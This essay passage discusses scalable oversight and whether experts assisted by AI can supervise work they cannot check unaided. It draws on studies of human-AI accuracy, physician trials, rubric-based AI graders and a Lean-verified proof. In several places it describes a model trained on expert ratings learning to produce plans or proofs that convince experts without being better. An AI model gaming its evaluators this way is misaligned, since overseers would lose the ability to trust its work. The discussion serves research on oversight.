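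*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with harder material, including graduate-level science, long documents and attempts to deceive. It used GPT-5 mini as the AI.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | AI, with unsure cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

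In a study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so sending exactly those items to people would have raised accuracy to almost 78%. Routing items by the model's confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

The type of assistance also matters. Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% by showing raters the search results and quotations that the checker had found. When raters also saw the checker's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. Xu and colleagues found that breaking a problem into smaller questions and giving people the ones the AI was unsure of did not help them detect deception. The raters in both studies were crowdworkers,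 so specialists might add more.

Trials with physicians are only somewhat more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomized trials published between 2024 and 2026. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In the third, published in 2026, AI help improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in any of the trials.

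Experts often fail to act on good advice from AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI advice only 35% to 47% of the time. Some also abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Experts can also be poor at catching an AI's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), where an AI system assessed teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its judgments and objected to 10% of its correct judgments.

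Specialization makes the problem worse, since nobody is an expert in every part of a complicated piece of work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collects scientists' comments on AI reviews of research papers. One scientist accepted a criticism as "reasonable" but admitted to not being an expert in the analysis it concerned. A developer that counted this as expert approval would be relying on little more than the AI's own opinion.

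People and AI sometimes judge better together than either does alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which they jointly assessed systematic reviews of medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With AI help, they usually did no better than the AI at identifying individual awakenings. But when they used it as a final check on their own work, their total counts, which matter for diagnosis, were often more accurate than the AI's. People and AI do better together when people still know something the model doesn't and the procedure applies that knowledge where the model is wrong.

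### Work that nobody can check by reading

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would take almost 24 years. The day after its release, Lean's community certified the proof as correct, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

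A Lean proof begins with a formal statement of the theorem. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. With the definitions in Lean's shared library, the statement takes only a few lines, so a mathematician can check it without reading the 17 million lines that the kernel checks.

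No program can check most long pieces of scientific or strategic work. Suppose a drug company asks a model for a ten-year plan to develop a painkiller safe for people who take lisinopril. The plan runs to 2,000 pages and recommends abandoning two other projects. Chemists can check the chemistry and statisticians can check the size of the trials, but if the plan depends on 200 independent judgments, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%.

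Even if every judgment is correct, the specialists can't tell whether one of the abandoned projects would have produced a better drug. The company will learn in ten years whether its painkiller works, and it may never learn whether the others would have. Reinforcement learning would need scores for many plans long before then. The specialists could write a rubric, but it would contain only the qualities they already recognize in a good plan. A model trained on it could learn to write plans that specialists find more convincing but that are no better.

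### Two readings of the trade in expert work

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to judge unaided. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can suggest that volume is the only problem. Whether the market for expert work is an early success for this research depends largely on whether it solves the problem of difficulty or the problem of volume.

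#### An early working form

On the more optimistic reading, AI graders that apply experts' criteria already provide scalable oversight. A pharmacist writes a standard once, and a grader applies it to hundreds of answers the pharmacist never sees. People supply the part they understand best, much as mathematicians check the statement of a theorem and let Lean check the proof.

Experiments support this division of labor. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared AI judges that rated how well models' answers used sources. A judge built with expert guidance agreed with the experts better than judges that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code built on their own. The expert-guided judge's agreement was still modest, with a correlation of 0.37 for the quality of whole answers.

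Experts can also guide a model in much less time than they would need to do the work themselves. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), an expert needed less than five minutes to criticize a model's draft, compared with an estimated two to four hours to write a response. At Mercor's average pay of $95 an hour, that is under $8 for each critique, compared with $190 to $380 for each written response.

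The best argument that people can keep supervising models as they improve is that supervisors don't need to be able to do the work themselves. The contractors who trained CriticGPT produced a critic that found more bugs than people like them could find unaided. If each generation of assisted experts can train a better assistant, the limit of what people can supervise may keep rising.

#### The hardest case remains untested

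The other reading is that everything developers buy is within human competence. An expert who writes a rubric has to know what a good answer contains. When vendors ask a second expert to solve a problem independently, they assume that a competent person can solve it. When an AI grader and a physician disagree, a panel can study the case and usually settle it. None of this is possible when the work is beyond every available expert, which is what makes scalable oversight difficult.

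This objection also applies to CriticGPT. The contractors could judge its critiques because they had planted the bugs themselves. Someone who planted a flaw in a ten-year research plan couldn't be sure that it resembled the flaws a more capable model would make. The results on assisted experts add to the doubt, since people contribute least where the AI is already better than they are.

Developers' purchases of expert judgment fit this second reading better. They show that developers can solve the problem of volume by spreading a limited supply of it over a very large number of answers. They provide almost no evidence about work too difficult for experts to judge, because a developer has no use for an expert's verdict on such work.

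#### Evidence that would separate them

Mathematics offers a way to test the hardest case. Researchers could have a model write long proofs in Lean and hide the results of the computer check. Mathematicians with AI assistants would supervise one copy of the model on proofs too long for them to verify, while a second copy trained directly on the computer's verdicts. At the end, the computer would check new proofs from both copies. The share of the possible improvement that human supervision achieved would be

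(score with assisted experts − starting score) / (score with computer checks − starting score).

If the model's share of valid proofs started at 20% and reached 60% with computer checks and 50% with assisted experts, the experts would have achieved 75% of the possible improvement. If that percentage stayed high as the proofs got longer and the models stronger, it would support the optimistic reading. If the experts' ratings kept rising while the share of valid proofs stalled, the model would have learned to convince the experts instead of proving theorems.

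Success in mathematics might not carry over to a drug company's plan, because a plan can fail through a combination of reasonable choices, while a failed proof has at least one identifiable bad step. Researchers could test expert judgment in science using experiments that are finished but unpublished. Models would propose which of several approaches to pursue, experts with AI assistants would reward the most promising proposals, and the researchers would compare the rewards with the actual results. It would be evidence for the optimistic reading, in the kind of work it most needs to cover, if assisted experts picked the approaches that worked more reliably than experts or AI alone, even when the experts couldn't follow the reasoning.
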